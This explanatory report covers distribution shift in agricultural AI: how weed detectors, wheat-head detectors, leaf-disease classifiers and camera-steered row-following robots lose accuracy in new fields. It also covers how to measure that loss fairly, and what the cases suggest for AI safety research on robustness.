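# Distribution shift in farm robots and what it teaches about deploying AI in open environments

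## What is distribution shift, and why do farms produce so much of it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of input and each correct answer appears, such as how many images show wet soil or how many of the plants in them are thistles. A system trained on one distribution can lose accuracy on another, even if its software hasn't changed. Farm robots encounter this constantly because they use cameras and learned models to tell plants apart, and plants, soil and light differ from field to field and from week to week.

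Suppose a company trains a weed detector on photographs of sugar beet seedlings in one field, and a farmer uses it a month later in another. By then the beets have several times as much leaf, other weeds have come up, and the soil may be a different colour. Even a much smaller change can cause trouble. In *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection*, Lottes, Behley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 1,500 images of beets at the two-leaf stage, when the plants averaged about 1 cm². They tested it on another part of the same field about ten days later, when the beets averaged 6 cm². The single-image version found only 45.5% of the weeds. It still found 94.1% of the beets, but more than a quarter of what it labelled as beet was something else, which suggests that it mistook many weeds for beets.

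*Self-learning algorithm gets better at weed detection*, a trade-press report by Tholhuijsen, describes a similar problem with a sprayer from Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. At a demonstration, the machine sprayed all the stray potato plants in a beet field and spared nearly all the beets. A week later, in the same field, it sprayed several beets and missed several potatoes. The beets had grown, and the first spraying had left the potatoes half dead. The training images contained neither, so the machine had caused part of the shift itself.

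### From camera image to action

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Transferring Plant Classification Systems to New Field Environments*, by Gogoll, Lottes and colleagues, describes how weeding machines treat plants one at a time with selective sprayers, lasers or mechanical tools. The commercial machines in *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* (2025) include the Avo, a spot-spraying robot from Ecorobotix, and the Robovator from Poulsen, a hoe whose moving blades work between the plants in a row. Harvesting robots locate ripe produce and pick or cut it. Scouting robots and drones only record what grows where, so that a person or another machine can treat it later. Some robots also use cameras to steer, including those in *LeCropFollow* (2026), which drive between rows of corn.

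*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of any such machine into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. *Agibot* (2026), which presents an open-source research robot, adds a final check of the outcome. An example is the sprayer tested in *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying* (Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues, 2020). It targeted volunteer potatoes, which sprout from tubers left behind by an earlier crop.

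Four cameras inside a lit box took a picture roughly every 25 cm, so each plant appeared in up to three overlapping pictures. A neural network drew a box around every plant it classed as potato or beet. The onboard computer converted the potato boxes from pixels into positions relative to the robot, assuming that every pixel covers a patch of ground of fixed size in a fixed place. The controller then used satellite positioning to work out which of 29 nozzles would pass over each potato, and opened those. Detecting a potato in one picture was enough to trigger a nozzle.

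Errors can enter anywhere along this chain. For a weeding robot in real beet fields, *BonnBot-I Plus* (Ahmadi, Halstead and colleagues, 2024) attributes a 14.7% loss to the vision system and a further 11.66% to the planning of weeding actions.

### Measures of accuracy

A detector like the Wageningen one outputs boxes, while a segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as soil, crop or weed, which outlines each plant. *PhenoBench* (2023), a set of drone images of beet fields, has hand-made pixel labels for crops, weeds and individual crop leaves.

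Take a field of 1,000 plants, of which 900 are beets and 100 are weeds. A detector flags 135 plants as weeds; 90 of them are weeds and 45 are beets. Precision, the share of flagged plants that really are weeds, is 90/135, or 0.67. Recall, the share of the weeds that the detector flagged, is 90/100, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90) = 0.77

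The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but a precision of 0.10.

Before this counting, researchers need a rule for when a predicted box matches a real plant. They use intersection over union. This is the area that the predicted box and the hand-drawn box share, divided by the total area the two cover. Two boxes 10 cm square, one shifted sideways by 5 cm, share 50 cm² and cover 150 cm², which gives 0.33. Ruigrok's team, like many others, required 0.5, so this prediction would count as a false alarm and the plant as missed. For segmentation, Gogoll and colleagues compute the same ratio over pixels for crop, weed and soil, and average the three. Detection studies also report mean average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall in one number.

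None of these scores measures how many weeds a robot kills. On single images, the Wageningen detector had a recall of 57% and a precision of 84%. When Ruigrok and colleagues had experts count plants in the field, the robot had sprayed 96% of the potatoes, against a target of more than 95%, and 3% of the beets, against a target of less than 5%. Repeated pictures gave the detector several chances to find each plant. Each nozzle also sprayed a strip about 10 cm wide, which probably killed undetected potatoes near detected ones. The wide spray also appeared to cause about half of the beet losses. A drop in an image score after a move to a new field is therefore a sign that the robot may work less well there, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much worse.

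### Kinds of shift

Write x for an image of a plant and y for its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Shifts differ in which of these factors changes. The terms vary between authors. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating class proportions, gives the three definitions below.

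**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. Dark peat, dusk light and a dusty lens all change how a beet looks in a photograph, but the correct label is still "beet". The growth of the Bonn beets is also covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues trace covariate shift to equipment faults (a blurred camera, a mounting that has begun to vibrate), weather outside the expected range, gaps in the training sample, and people using a machine where its designers did not intend.

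**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, changes the class proportions, p(y), while each class looks as it did before. The detector in the example above flagged 90% of weeds and 5% of beets. In a cleaner field, with 20 weeds among 1,000 plants, the same rates would mean flagging 18 weeds and 49 beets. Precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.27 and F1 from 0.77 to 0.41. With 500 weeds among 1,000 plants, precision would rise to 0.95. Comparing scores between fields can therefore mislead even when the detector handles each kind of plant equally well in both.

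Weed control itself changes the proportions. *WeedsGalore* (2025), a set of drone images of maize, includes a test field where spraying had removed most weeds from half the patches, while the other half were overgrown. Complete weed cover was a common cause of failure there, but leaves also overlap where weeds are that dense, so the inputs change along with the proportions.

**Concept shift** changes the link between appearance and label, p(y | x). A potato plant is the crop in a potato field but a weed in a beet field, where Dutch law requires the farmer to remove it because it can spread blight. In *Detecting Volunteer Cotton Plants in a Corn Field with Deep Learning* (2022), the weeds are cotton plants grown from seed left over from the previous season's harvest. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026), which presents a model that locates plants named in a text prompt, lists maize among its weeds. The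 label depends on what the farmer meant to grow, which a close-up of the plant can't show. A picture wide enough to include the rows might show it, and a setting that tells the machine which crop it is in would also provide the answer. Concept shift is therefore easier to handle on farms than you would expect from the mathematics, as long as someone updates the setting when the crop changes.

**New classes** appear when a field holds a species that the training data lacked. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift; Hodge and colleagues use that term more broadly and treat an added class as a form of label shift. A model with a fixed list of labels cannot classify the new species correctly. The Wageningen detector had two classes, beet and potato, and it sometimes marked unfamiliar weeds, and occasionally a rock, as potato. These errors wasted some herbicide.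 If it had marked the weeds as beet, they would have kept growing.

### What varies on a farm

Growth is the fastest source of change, and it makes weeding difficult. Tholhuijsen notes that weeds are easiest to control as seedlings, which is also when they are hardest to tell from crop seedlings. Seasons change the whole scene. *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (2025) shows this with aerial views of Ghaziabad, India, in the rainy and dry seasons. Storms and heat also disrupt plants' usual growth, so beets may look different in May from one year to the next.

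Conditions can vary within a single field as well as between regions. *AI in Agriculture* (2025) points out that two sides of one field can have different microclimates. The Wageningen trial had sandy and peaty plots in the same field, and there were more false detections on the peaty plots, which had more small weeds.

Biology also contributes to distribution shift. *FoMo4Wheat* (2025) observes that crop plants of the same species differ with cultivar (the bred variety), growth stage, cultivation practice and light. It names iNatAg as the largest public collection of agricultural images, with 4.7 million pictures of 1,986 species.

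Farmers also add variation through the planting pattern. Row crops, unlike weeds, stand at regular distances, and Lottes and colleagues used this regularity as a second clue to a plant's identity. But the distances differ from farm to farm. In their simulations, they varied the gap between plants in a row from 15 to 25 cm and the gap between rows from 30 to 60 cm. Around Valthermond, where the Wageningen team worked, growers commonly sow barley among the beets to shield them from blowing sand, so those fields contain a second plant that isn't a weed.

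The camera is the last source of shift and the easiest to forget. Gogoll and colleagues treat a change of camera or robot as a transfer problem in its own right, even when both fields grow beet. A change of viewpoint can matter even more. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) compared four weed datasets, some from drones and one from ground level, in which the size of the labelled boxes varied by nearly three orders of magnitude. Most detectors failed almost completely when moved directly from one dataset to another. *WeedNet* (2025) addresses a related gap between photographs the public posts on the nature site iNaturalist and images researchers take in fields.

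These factors multiply, so five growth stages, four soils, three kinds of light, three cameras and ten crops make 1,800 combinations. A morning's photography in one field captures one of them. Prabhakar and colleagues say weed datasets typically cover one location, one growth stage and one weed species. If a crop has one season a year, a team that misses a growth stage may have to wait twelve months to photograph it.

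A factory can hold most of this constant, but a farm machine cannot. Its driving also serves a working process, such as seeding or threshing, and the driving and the process each place their own demands on speed and timing. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that farm machines need their own way of specifying operating conditions, the circumstances in which a system is approved to run. However, the approved conditions can differ from those covered by the training data. A weeder approved for beets of any size but trained mostly on images of seedlings can be out of distribution when it meets large beets, even though it is within its operating conditions.

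### A named problem in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists robustness to distributional change as a research problem. They wanted a model that trains on one distribution and runs on another to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that made many errors on noisy speech, often with high confidence. They also imagined a cleaning robot that carries harsh chemicals from the factory floor into an office. They warned that a safety check can fail silently if it relies on a learned model, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear.

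The paper also explains why a standard statistical correction falls short. If only the inputs have changed, one can reweight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), the input's frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in training. When a model trained on seedlings encounters large beets, that ratio is enormous or infinite. The assumption that only the inputs have changed is also untestable without labels from the new setting, because unlabelled images can show that a field looks different but not that potatoes now count as weeds.

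*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) listed distributional shift among the safety problems for learning agents, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, still treat it as a way AI can cause unintended harm. They caution that a difference in distribution does not by itself prove failure, and that a larger difference need not mean a larger risk. A rare change in the wrong place can matter even when average performance holds steady.

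### Farms as a proposed test bed

The proposal is to use farms to study how AI systems behave outside controlled settings. Crops return every season, so researchers can run the same machine on the same land under naturally different conditions. They can also return many times within a season. The robot in *AgriChrono* (2025) made 160 recorded traversals of one canola field at different times of day as the crop developed. Researchers can also count the outcomes. After the Wageningen robot had passed, experts walked the plots and counted the potatoes and beets it had sprayed. This kind of ground truth is hard to get for an AI system that gives advice or writes software.

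Moreover, most errors harm only plants. A wrongly hoed beet is a small loss, and a farm can bear many of them during an experiment. Errors with chemicals can do more harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models, warns that a machine that confuses crops and weeds may apply pesticide in the wrong place and contaminate the surroundings, with effects that appear late and far apart.

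People are the serious exception, because farm workers or passers-by may be in the way of a heavy machine. The vehicle that carried the Wageningen sprayer weighs 1,850 kg without an implement.

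## How much accuracy is lost when plant recognition moves to a new farm?

Researchers usually measure the loss by testing a model on held-out images from its source field and on images from the target field, then subtracting the second accuracy from the first. But part of the difference may arise because the target images are harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) argue in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, that a fair comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes only the training data.

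The usual measure of the loss is a model's score on the fields where it was trained minus its score on the new farm. The fair measure is the score of a model trained on the new farm minus the score of the imported model, with both tested on the new farm. The two measures differ by the gap between locally trained models' scores in the two places. That gap is the difference in difficulty between the places, and it would remain even if every farm trained its own model.

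However, measuring s(T, T) requires about as many labelled images from the target fields as from the source fields. Hardly anyone has that many, and those who do don't need to import a model. Koh and colleagues therefore compromised by training the comparison model on a mixture of source and target images.

### The loss in wheat detection

Koh and colleagues' agricultural example is the detection of wheat heads, the spikes that hold the grain. Breeders count heads to estimate how much a variety can yield. The images come from *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021), which contains 6,515 overhead photographs from 12 countries, with boxes around 275,187 heads. The photographs were taken in 47 sessions, each at one place, on one occasion, with one sensor. Koh and colleagues treated each session as a domain, training on 18 European sessions and testing on 21 from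 North America and Australia.

Their score is the number of correctly detected heads divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. They computed it for each image, averaged it within each session and then averaged the session scores. It is stricter than F1. The weed detector in the earlier worked example, with 90 correct detections, 10 misses and 45 false alarms, had an F1 of 0.77 but would get 0.62 here.

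The detector trained on European images scored 77.1% on European images held back from training and 51.2% on the test sessions, a loss of 25.9 points by the usual measure. For the fair comparison, Koh and colleagues split each test session in half at random. They put one half into the training set in place of an equal number of European images and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3%, and the one trained only on European images scored 49.6% on the same test images. The shift therefore accounts for a loss of 13.7 points, and the loss by the usual measure is nearly twice that.

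The gap of 13.7 may be slightly low, because the mixed model had to fit wheat from three continents and the team had tuned its settings for unfamiliar fields. But augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips or altered colours) might have narrowed the gap, and the team trained without it. The wheat result is also a poor guide to the average farm, since the team chose datasets for the benchmark because accuracy dropped on them and left out several where it barely did.

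Individual sessions varied widely:

| Test session | Mixed training | European training only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Ciudad Obregón, Mexico, 23 March 2020 | 65.6% | 63.3% | 2.3 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, 25 May 2017, grain filling | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, 20 March 2020 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, 2 April 2020 | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |

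A model that had trained on some of the Kansas wheat did well there, but one that hadn't did poorly, so distribution shift caused most of the second model's errors. Both models did poorly on the Arizona wheat, where the photographs had strong contrast and leaves hid some of the heads. A company that tested its European detector only in Saskatoon would wrongly conclude that it loses almost no accuracy on new farms.

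Koh and colleagues also tried Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever session in the training data currently has the highest loss. The hope is that a model that can handle the hardest of these sessions will also handle a new one. Group DRO scored 47.9% on the full set of test images, against 51.2% for ordinary training. Scores varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the method may not have done harm, but it didn't help. A likely reason is that the hardest session in Europe may not resemble a field in Arizona.

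### Wheat detection in 2026

Newer detectors still perform better in some countries than in others. Saksena's *Beyond the Aggregate Score* compared nine of them by country, all from the YOLO and RF-DETR families and available on Hugging Face. All nine did best on the Chinese images. Most YOLO models did worst on images from the United States, while every RF-DETR model did worst on those from Australia.

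The pages published with the models report mean average precision, so their figures can't be compared with the accuracies that Koh and colleagues reported. The best of the nine models, YOLOv11x, scored 74.3% overall. A middling model scored 89.5% in China and 60.9% in the United States, according to *YOLOv8m Finetuned on Global Wheat Head Dataset*, by the Hugging Face account dronefreak. The weakest model scored 79.8% in China and 35.4% in Australia, according to DetectionBench's *RF-DETR Nano Finetuned on Global Wheat Head Dataset*.

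These gaps reflect both the shift and the difficulty of some of the images, and nobody trained a detector in each country to separate the two effects. Going by the image counts that David and colleagues list, 250 of the 605 American test images come from the Arizona site, where even partly local training gave poor results. The 200 Chinese images match two sessions at one research station, a week apart in May.

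YOLOv8m beats RF-DETR Nano by about 2 points on images from the United States and by 34 on images from Australia. Both models were tested on the same images, so difficulty alone can't explain why RF-DETR Nano's accuracy fell so much further. Resolution might explain it, because wheat heads are small and RF-DETR Nano works on images 384 pixels wide, compared with 640 for YOLOv8m. A buyer who looked only at the overall scores, 69.6% for YOLOv8m and 53.8% for RF-DETR Nano, would overestimate the gap between the models in the United States and underestimate it in Australia.

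Overall scores also depend on who contributed the most pictures, and nearly 44% of these test images come from the United States. David and colleagues had found the same problem in their 2020 competition, where averaging over all images made the largest collections count the most. They fixed it by averaging over sessions instead, as Koh and colleagues also did.

### The same plants in training and test

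Many benchmarks overstate a model's accuracy on the farm where its training images were taken. Researchers commonly shuffle their images and set some aside for testing. If the collection holds several pictures of the same plant, some end up in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then do well by matching a test picture to a nearly identical one in the training set.

PlantVillage, the most popular collection for plant-disease recognition, holds about 54,000 photographs of single leaves from 14 crop species, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" or "tomato, healthy". *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a maize classifier that was right on 771 of 772 PlantVillage leaves. The paper calls this result optimistic because the collection contains several pictures of the same leaves, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and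 others in the test set.

A test set with a different name can still contain the training data. For a harder test, the same researchers turned to another public collection of maize leaves, but much of it consisted of near-duplicates of PlantVillage, the classifier's training data. The classifier detected disease in all 800 of the near-duplicates sampled. After the researchers removed the duplicates, only 336 images remained.

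*AgrI Challenge* (Brahimi, Laabassi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose when the plants and the place stay the same but different people take the photos. Eleven student teams and the organisers each photographed six tree species over two days on the grounds of an agronomy school in Algiers, choosing their own cameras, angles and distances. The researchers then trained a model on each group's photos and tested it on 30% of that group's own images and on everyone else's.

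The models averaged 97.4% accuracy on their own group's images and 81.2% on other groups' images, so errors rose about sevenfold. A second, more modern type of network fell from 98.6% to 87.2%. Every group's images were used to test both its own models and other groups' models, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out in these averages.

Some of the gap probably comes from inflated home scores. A few teams had padded their collections with video frames or near-identical shots. Brahimi and colleagues removed 7,209 duplicates, but their filter relied on matching digital fingerprints, so it could miss slightly different frames of the same tree.

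The home score also did not help in choosing between datasets. The model trained on the organisers' pictures had the second-highest home score of the twelve models of the first type, 98.6%, but the lowest away score, 68.3%.

### Backgrounds that give the answer away

A model can also score well on images from its own dataset by relying on something other than the plant. The PlantVillage dataset is the best-documented case. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained a network on it that reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out images. On 121 other photographs, which they found by web search and checked by eye, accuracy fell to 31.4%. Random guessing among the 38 classes would give 2.6%.

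The pictures in this test came from sources such as agricultural advisory services, not from a field trial, though the result is often retold as a failure in the field. With only 121 pictures, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. Mohanty and colleagues thought a larger and more varied dataset would be enough to fix the problem.

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) suspected that the data were at fault and reduced each photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A simple model trained on these pixels named the right crop and disease 49.0% of the time. The same procedure on images of handwritten digits gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

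PlantVillage's photographers laid picked leaves on a grey or black surface outdoors, in sun or under cloud, and photographed them with a single camera. If they photographed most of the leaves with one disease in one afternoon, the background's shade of grey in those photographs is a clue to the disease. A network trained on the whole image can use that clue as easily as Noyan's model did, but the clue doesn't help with anyone else's photographs.

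The background can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Mohanty's team found that cutting out the backgrounds lowered accuracy on PlantVillage by less than one percentage point, yet the model that reached only 31.4% on the web images was trained on these cut-out leaves. Cutting out the background also doesn't remove differences in lighting, because the same light falls on the leaf.

Noyan also tested this using a single number per picture, its blurriness, and got 11.7% accuracy from whole images and 10.0% from the leaves alone. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result because PlantVillage's classes differ greatly in size, so a model that always named the most common class would also beat the 2.6% expected from random guessing. Class size can't explain the 49% accuracy from eight pixels, because no class makes up anywhere near half the collection.

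Shortcuts of this kind are hard to train away. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) trained a model on 15 PlantVillage classes, using equal shares of original images, leaves on a black background, and leaves on random noise. The model still correctly classified 23.6% of test images with the leaf blacked out.

Molhi and colleagues compare this accuracy with 6.7% for random guessing. That baseline is too low, because always guessing the largest class, which makes up 15.5% of their images, would do better. Still, the model's F1 averaged over classes was 0.26, far higher than it could get by naming one class every time, so the blacked-out images contained usable clues. Some of these may have come from the leaf itself. Molhi and colleagues point out that its outline survives the blacking-out. They also located leaves by colour,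 so patches of brown, diseased tissue may have been treated as background and left visible.

*TinyCNN* (2026) uses Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. When a model trained on PlantVillage is given photographs taken in natural surroundings, the highlighted areas shift from the leaf to the background. This shift coincides with the loss of accuracy, which fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove that one causes the other.

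### From the laboratory to natural surroundings

In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on PlantVillage and another on PlantDoc, a collection of about 2,600 photographs with cluttered natural backgrounds. The PlantVillage model had an F1 of 0.989 on its own held-out images and 0.115 on PlantDoc's, a drop of 0.87. But the model trained on PlantDoc reached only 0.574 on the same PlantDoc images. The fair measure of the loss is the gap between the two models on those images, which is 0.46. The rest of the drop, nearly half, reflects how hard it is to learn from a small set of messy pictures. With more PlantDoc images to train on, the local model would presumably do better, and the fair loss would grow.

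The measured loss depends on the choice of comparison model. Nalwanga and colleagues trained a third classifier on a pool of six collections from three continents, including PlantDoc. It scored 0.379 on PlantDoc. When this mixed model is used for comparison, as in the wheat study, the loss shrinks to 0.26. But PlantDoc makes up only 1.5% of the pool, so the mixed model was trained on very little local data. When a study reports a fair loss, readers need to know how much target data was used to train the comparison model.

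Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026), in *AgriPath*, found an even larger loss. They divided images of 65 combinations of crop and disease into laboratory and field pictures, and trained separate models on each:

| Training images (ConvNeXt-Tiny network) | F1 on laboratory images | F1 on field images |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 0.975 | 0.063 |
| Field only | 0.128 | 0.788 |

On field images, the model trained on laboratory images scored 0.73 lower than the model trained on field images. The reverse move was even worse, with the field-trained model failing almost completely on laboratory images. Those images have plain backgrounds and even light, and a model trained on them finds them easy to classify, so their difficulty can't explain the failure.

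Part of the loss occurs because some combinations of crop and disease are found mostly in one setting, so a model trained in the other had few examples of them. Mooraj and colleagues balanced the classes where they could, but they didn't have enough field photographs to do so everywhere. Their figures therefore reflect both a change in appearance and a change in which diseases are present.

### Which changes cost most?

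Changes of setting and viewpoint reduced accuracy the most. Moving from picked leaves on a plain surface to plants in natural surroundings removed most of the accuracy in both disease studies. The weed detectors that Prabhakar's team moved between drone and ground-level datasets did no better. Buyers can at least notice such a change easily before they use the machine. A detector trained on drone images should be tested on a tractor before it is used on one.

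Smaller differences in photography are harder to notice but can still reduce accuracy substantially. Among the Algiers teams, accuracy fell by 16 points even though the season, species and grounds were the same. The teams used more than 40 phone models, but their habits probably mattered too, since a model trained only on leaves has little basis for recognizing a tree by its bark. One team photographed both leaves and trunks, and models trained on its pictures transferred best, at 87.8% and 93.0% for the two types of network.

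The accuracy lost to a change of region is the least certain, because other things almost always change with the region. Wheat images from Kansas and France differed in variety, planting and camera, and Koh and colleagues couldn't tell which of these caused the drop. Satellite images could help separate the causes, since they don't depend on an individual photographer. *A Benchmark for Geographic Distribution Shift in Smallholder Agroforestry* uses them to test the detection of single trees on Indian farms across several agro-ecological zones, which differ in climate and soil. According to the paper, nobody had previously evaluated how well tree detectors work when moved between such zones.

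Much of the accuracy lost to misidentified species is avoidable, because a farmer knows which crop is growing in the field and can supply its name. The PlantVillage model of Nalwanga and colleagues failed on PlantDoc largely because it could no longer identify the crop. Its F1 for the crop alone fell from 0.994 to 0.233. When Mohanty and colleagues supplied the crop's name, accuracy on their web images rose from 31.4% to 47.9%. This doesn't work for unknown weeds, since no one can enter those in advance.

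The results for season are the most contradictory. In Kansas, the wheat sessions ran from just after flowering to ripening, and the loss stayed between 19.6 and 24.4 points, so growth stage made little difference. In the Bonn beet field, a network missed more than half the weeds after just ten days of growth. The training data probably explain the difference, because the European wheat sessions covered all those growth stages, while the beet network had trained only on plants with two leaves.

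## Why do robots that drive between crop rows fail in unfamiliar fields?

Most of the losses described so far were measured on still images. Navigation gives a more direct measure, because a robot that misjudges its position between two rows soon hits a plant, and researchers can record how far it drove before that. The best-documented robots that drive between rows are small and travel under the leaves of maize (corn). They measure plants for breeders, and they can pull weeds or sow cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. Larger machines that drive over the crop can't do these jobs once the maize is tall.

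### Why the robots steer by camera

Tractors steer by satellite positioning, which is accurate to a few centimetres with a correction signal. But under the canopy, leaves weaken the satellite signals and reflections distort them. The rows are about 0.75 m apart, which leaves the robots in *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* (2024) about 0.15 m of clearance on each side. A robot that starts in the middle and points 5° away from the row's direction uses up that clearance in 1.7 m, or about two seconds at 0.9 m/s, the speed in the most recent trials.

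Laser scanners, which measure distances from reflected light, work under the canopy. But they register a hanging leaf, which the robot can push through, the same way as a stalk, which blocks it. In *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (2021), Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues presented CropFollow, a system that steers by camera. Their horizontal laser did not detect young maize because the plants were shorter than the robot. The laser cost about $1,500 and the camera about $30.

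They also tried software that tracks a robot's movement from one image to the next, but its position estimate drifted by far more than the width of the lane between two rows. Such software corrects drift by recognising places the robot has already passed, and a robot driving down a 400 m row doesn't pass any place twice.

A model can learn to tell leaves from stalks in camera images. The robot's steering then depends on how closely the field resembles the training data.

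### From image to steering command

CropFollow's network took an image and directly output two numbers: the robot's heading relative to the row and its position between the rows. A person could not check how it had arrived at them. Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating CropFollow++*, added an intermediate step that people can inspect. The new system works like this:

1. A forward-facing camera takes a colour picture.
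2. A neural network converts the picture into three heatmaps, which are grids of 56 by 80 cells where a higher value marks a more likely location. One heatmap locates the vanishing point, where the two rows appear to meet in the distance. The others locate the points where the left row and the right row cross the bottom edge of the picture.
3. The software takes the cell with the highest value in each heatmap.
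4. From these three points, it calculates the robot's heading and position.
5. A controller works out a path along the middle of the lane and sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The cycle then repeats with a new picture.

Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues, in *AdaCropFollow*, set out the geometry behind step 4. Let u_V, u_L and u_R be the horizontal pixel positions of the vanishing point, the left point and the right point. Let c be the centre of the picture and f the camera's focal length in pixels. Then:

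heading = arctan((u_V − c) / f)

position = (c − u_L) / (u_R − u_L)

To find the robot's position, the software first rotates the picture to correct for its heading and tilt. The position ranges from 0, directly over the left row, to 1, over the right row.

If f is 200 and the vanishing point is 14 pixels right of centre, the robot is pointing 4° too far left. If the left row crosses the bottom edge 120 pixels left of centre and the right row crosses it 80 pixels right of centre, the robot is 120/200, or 0.6, of the way across the lane from the left row. In a 0.75 m lane, that is 7.5 cm right of the middle, so the robot has lost half its clearance on that side.

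People labelling the training images can place the three points even where they can't see the stalks, by extending the line of a row to the edge of the picture. *CA-Cut* (2025), which presents a training method for models that predict these points, notes that the obvious alternative, labelling pixels by colour, often fails under the canopy because leaves hide much of the scene. The heatmaps also provide a measure of confidence, which CropFollow lacked. A leaf across the lens could produce a wildly wrong estimate, and CropFollow had no way to reject it.

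### How far the robots drove

A person intervened whenever the robot crashed into the stalks. CropFollow averaged 485 m per intervention, a little more than one long row, and a laser-based system averaged 286 m. CropFollow's average includes early-season driving, when the laser system could not run. On the 3.7 km of late-season rows that both systems drove, CropFollow needed 7 interventions (one every 532 m) and the laser system needed 13 (one every 287 m). Without the inertial sensor, which measures the robot's turning and acceleration, CropFollow needed 8 interventions and the laser system needed 72.

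The 485 m average comes from only ten interventions in 4.8 km. If they occurred independently, the true average could be anywhere from about 260 m to 1,000 m. The average also depends heavily on the field. When the team picked a difficult field, with a sharp curve, gaps and weeds, CropFollow needed three interventions in 600 m.

In 2024, Sivakumar and colleagues tested both camera systems in late-season fields where leaves often blocked the view. Over about 1.9 km each, CropFollow had 33 collisions (one every 58 m) and CropFollow++ had 13 (one every 146 m). CropFollow's collision rate was about nine times as high as in its own late-season trials three years earlier, so the change of fields seems to have affected the rate more than the change of software did.

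CropFollow++ then steered several robots that sowed cover crops. According to *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++*, they drove 25.3 km and averaged 767 m between interventions. The 767 m average can't be compared directly with 146 m per collision, because these robots could recover from some collisions without help.

Robots that view the rows from above have an easier task. In *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields*, De Silva, Cielniak and Gao (2023) report that a person took over from the robot four times in 4.5 km of commercial fields, once because of a pothole. The clearer view probably helped, though the crops, the robot and the ground were different too.

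### Causes of failure

Large gaps in the rows were the most common cause of CropFollow's failures, and its training images contained no such gaps. Blocked sensors and bumpy ground caused a few more failures. The laser system rarely failed at gaps, because its designers had prepared it for them, but even a few leaves in front of the sensor could make it crash. Sivakumar and colleagues expected more training data to fix CropFollow's problem with gaps, but regarded the laser's problem with leaves as a limit of the sensor.

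Gaps in crop rows were still causing failures in 2024. *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* lists them as a cause, along with weeds, blocked views, planting errors, bumps, bad starts and hardware faults. *LeCropFollow* attributes about half of these failures to irregularities in the field, such as gaps.

Only some of these causes are distribution shift. Weeds and hanging leaves are covariate shift, because they change how a lane looks but not the correct path. Gaps and planting errors also break the geometric assumption that there is a row on each side. When the left row is missing, the software still has to produce a left point. Bumps and hardware faults are a different problem, because the robot may hit a plant even when the model estimates its position correctly.

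The robot's own steering can also cause distribution shift. Once the robot drifts towards one row, its camera takes pictures unlike those from the middle of the lane, so one error makes the next more likely. The CropFollow team prepared for this by driving in zigzags while collecting some of the training images.

The team also found that a model trained on early-season maize did poorly on late-season maize, and vice versa. Training on an equal mixture of the two gave the best accuracy across the whole season. For a fixed number of labelled images, taking a few from each of many drives worked better than taking many from a few drives. *AdaCropFollow*, which tests a way of adapting the model to new fields, found that CropFollow++ trained only on early maize misjudged the robot's position in late maize by an average of 18% to 26% of the lane's width. In a 0.75 m lane, that is 13 to 20 cm, about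 as much as the robot's total clearance.

A model's accuracy on images only roughly predicts how well a robot will drive, as with the Wageningen sprayer. The CropFollow team trained one model on 100 images and another on nearly 21,000. Their average heading errors were 6.3° and 2.0°, but at 22 images a second, both drove a test row without intervention. Frequent corrections and the inertial sensor made up for the first model's larger errors. At 2.3 images a second, the model trained on 100 images failed, while the other still needed no intervention.

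### Crash detection and recovery

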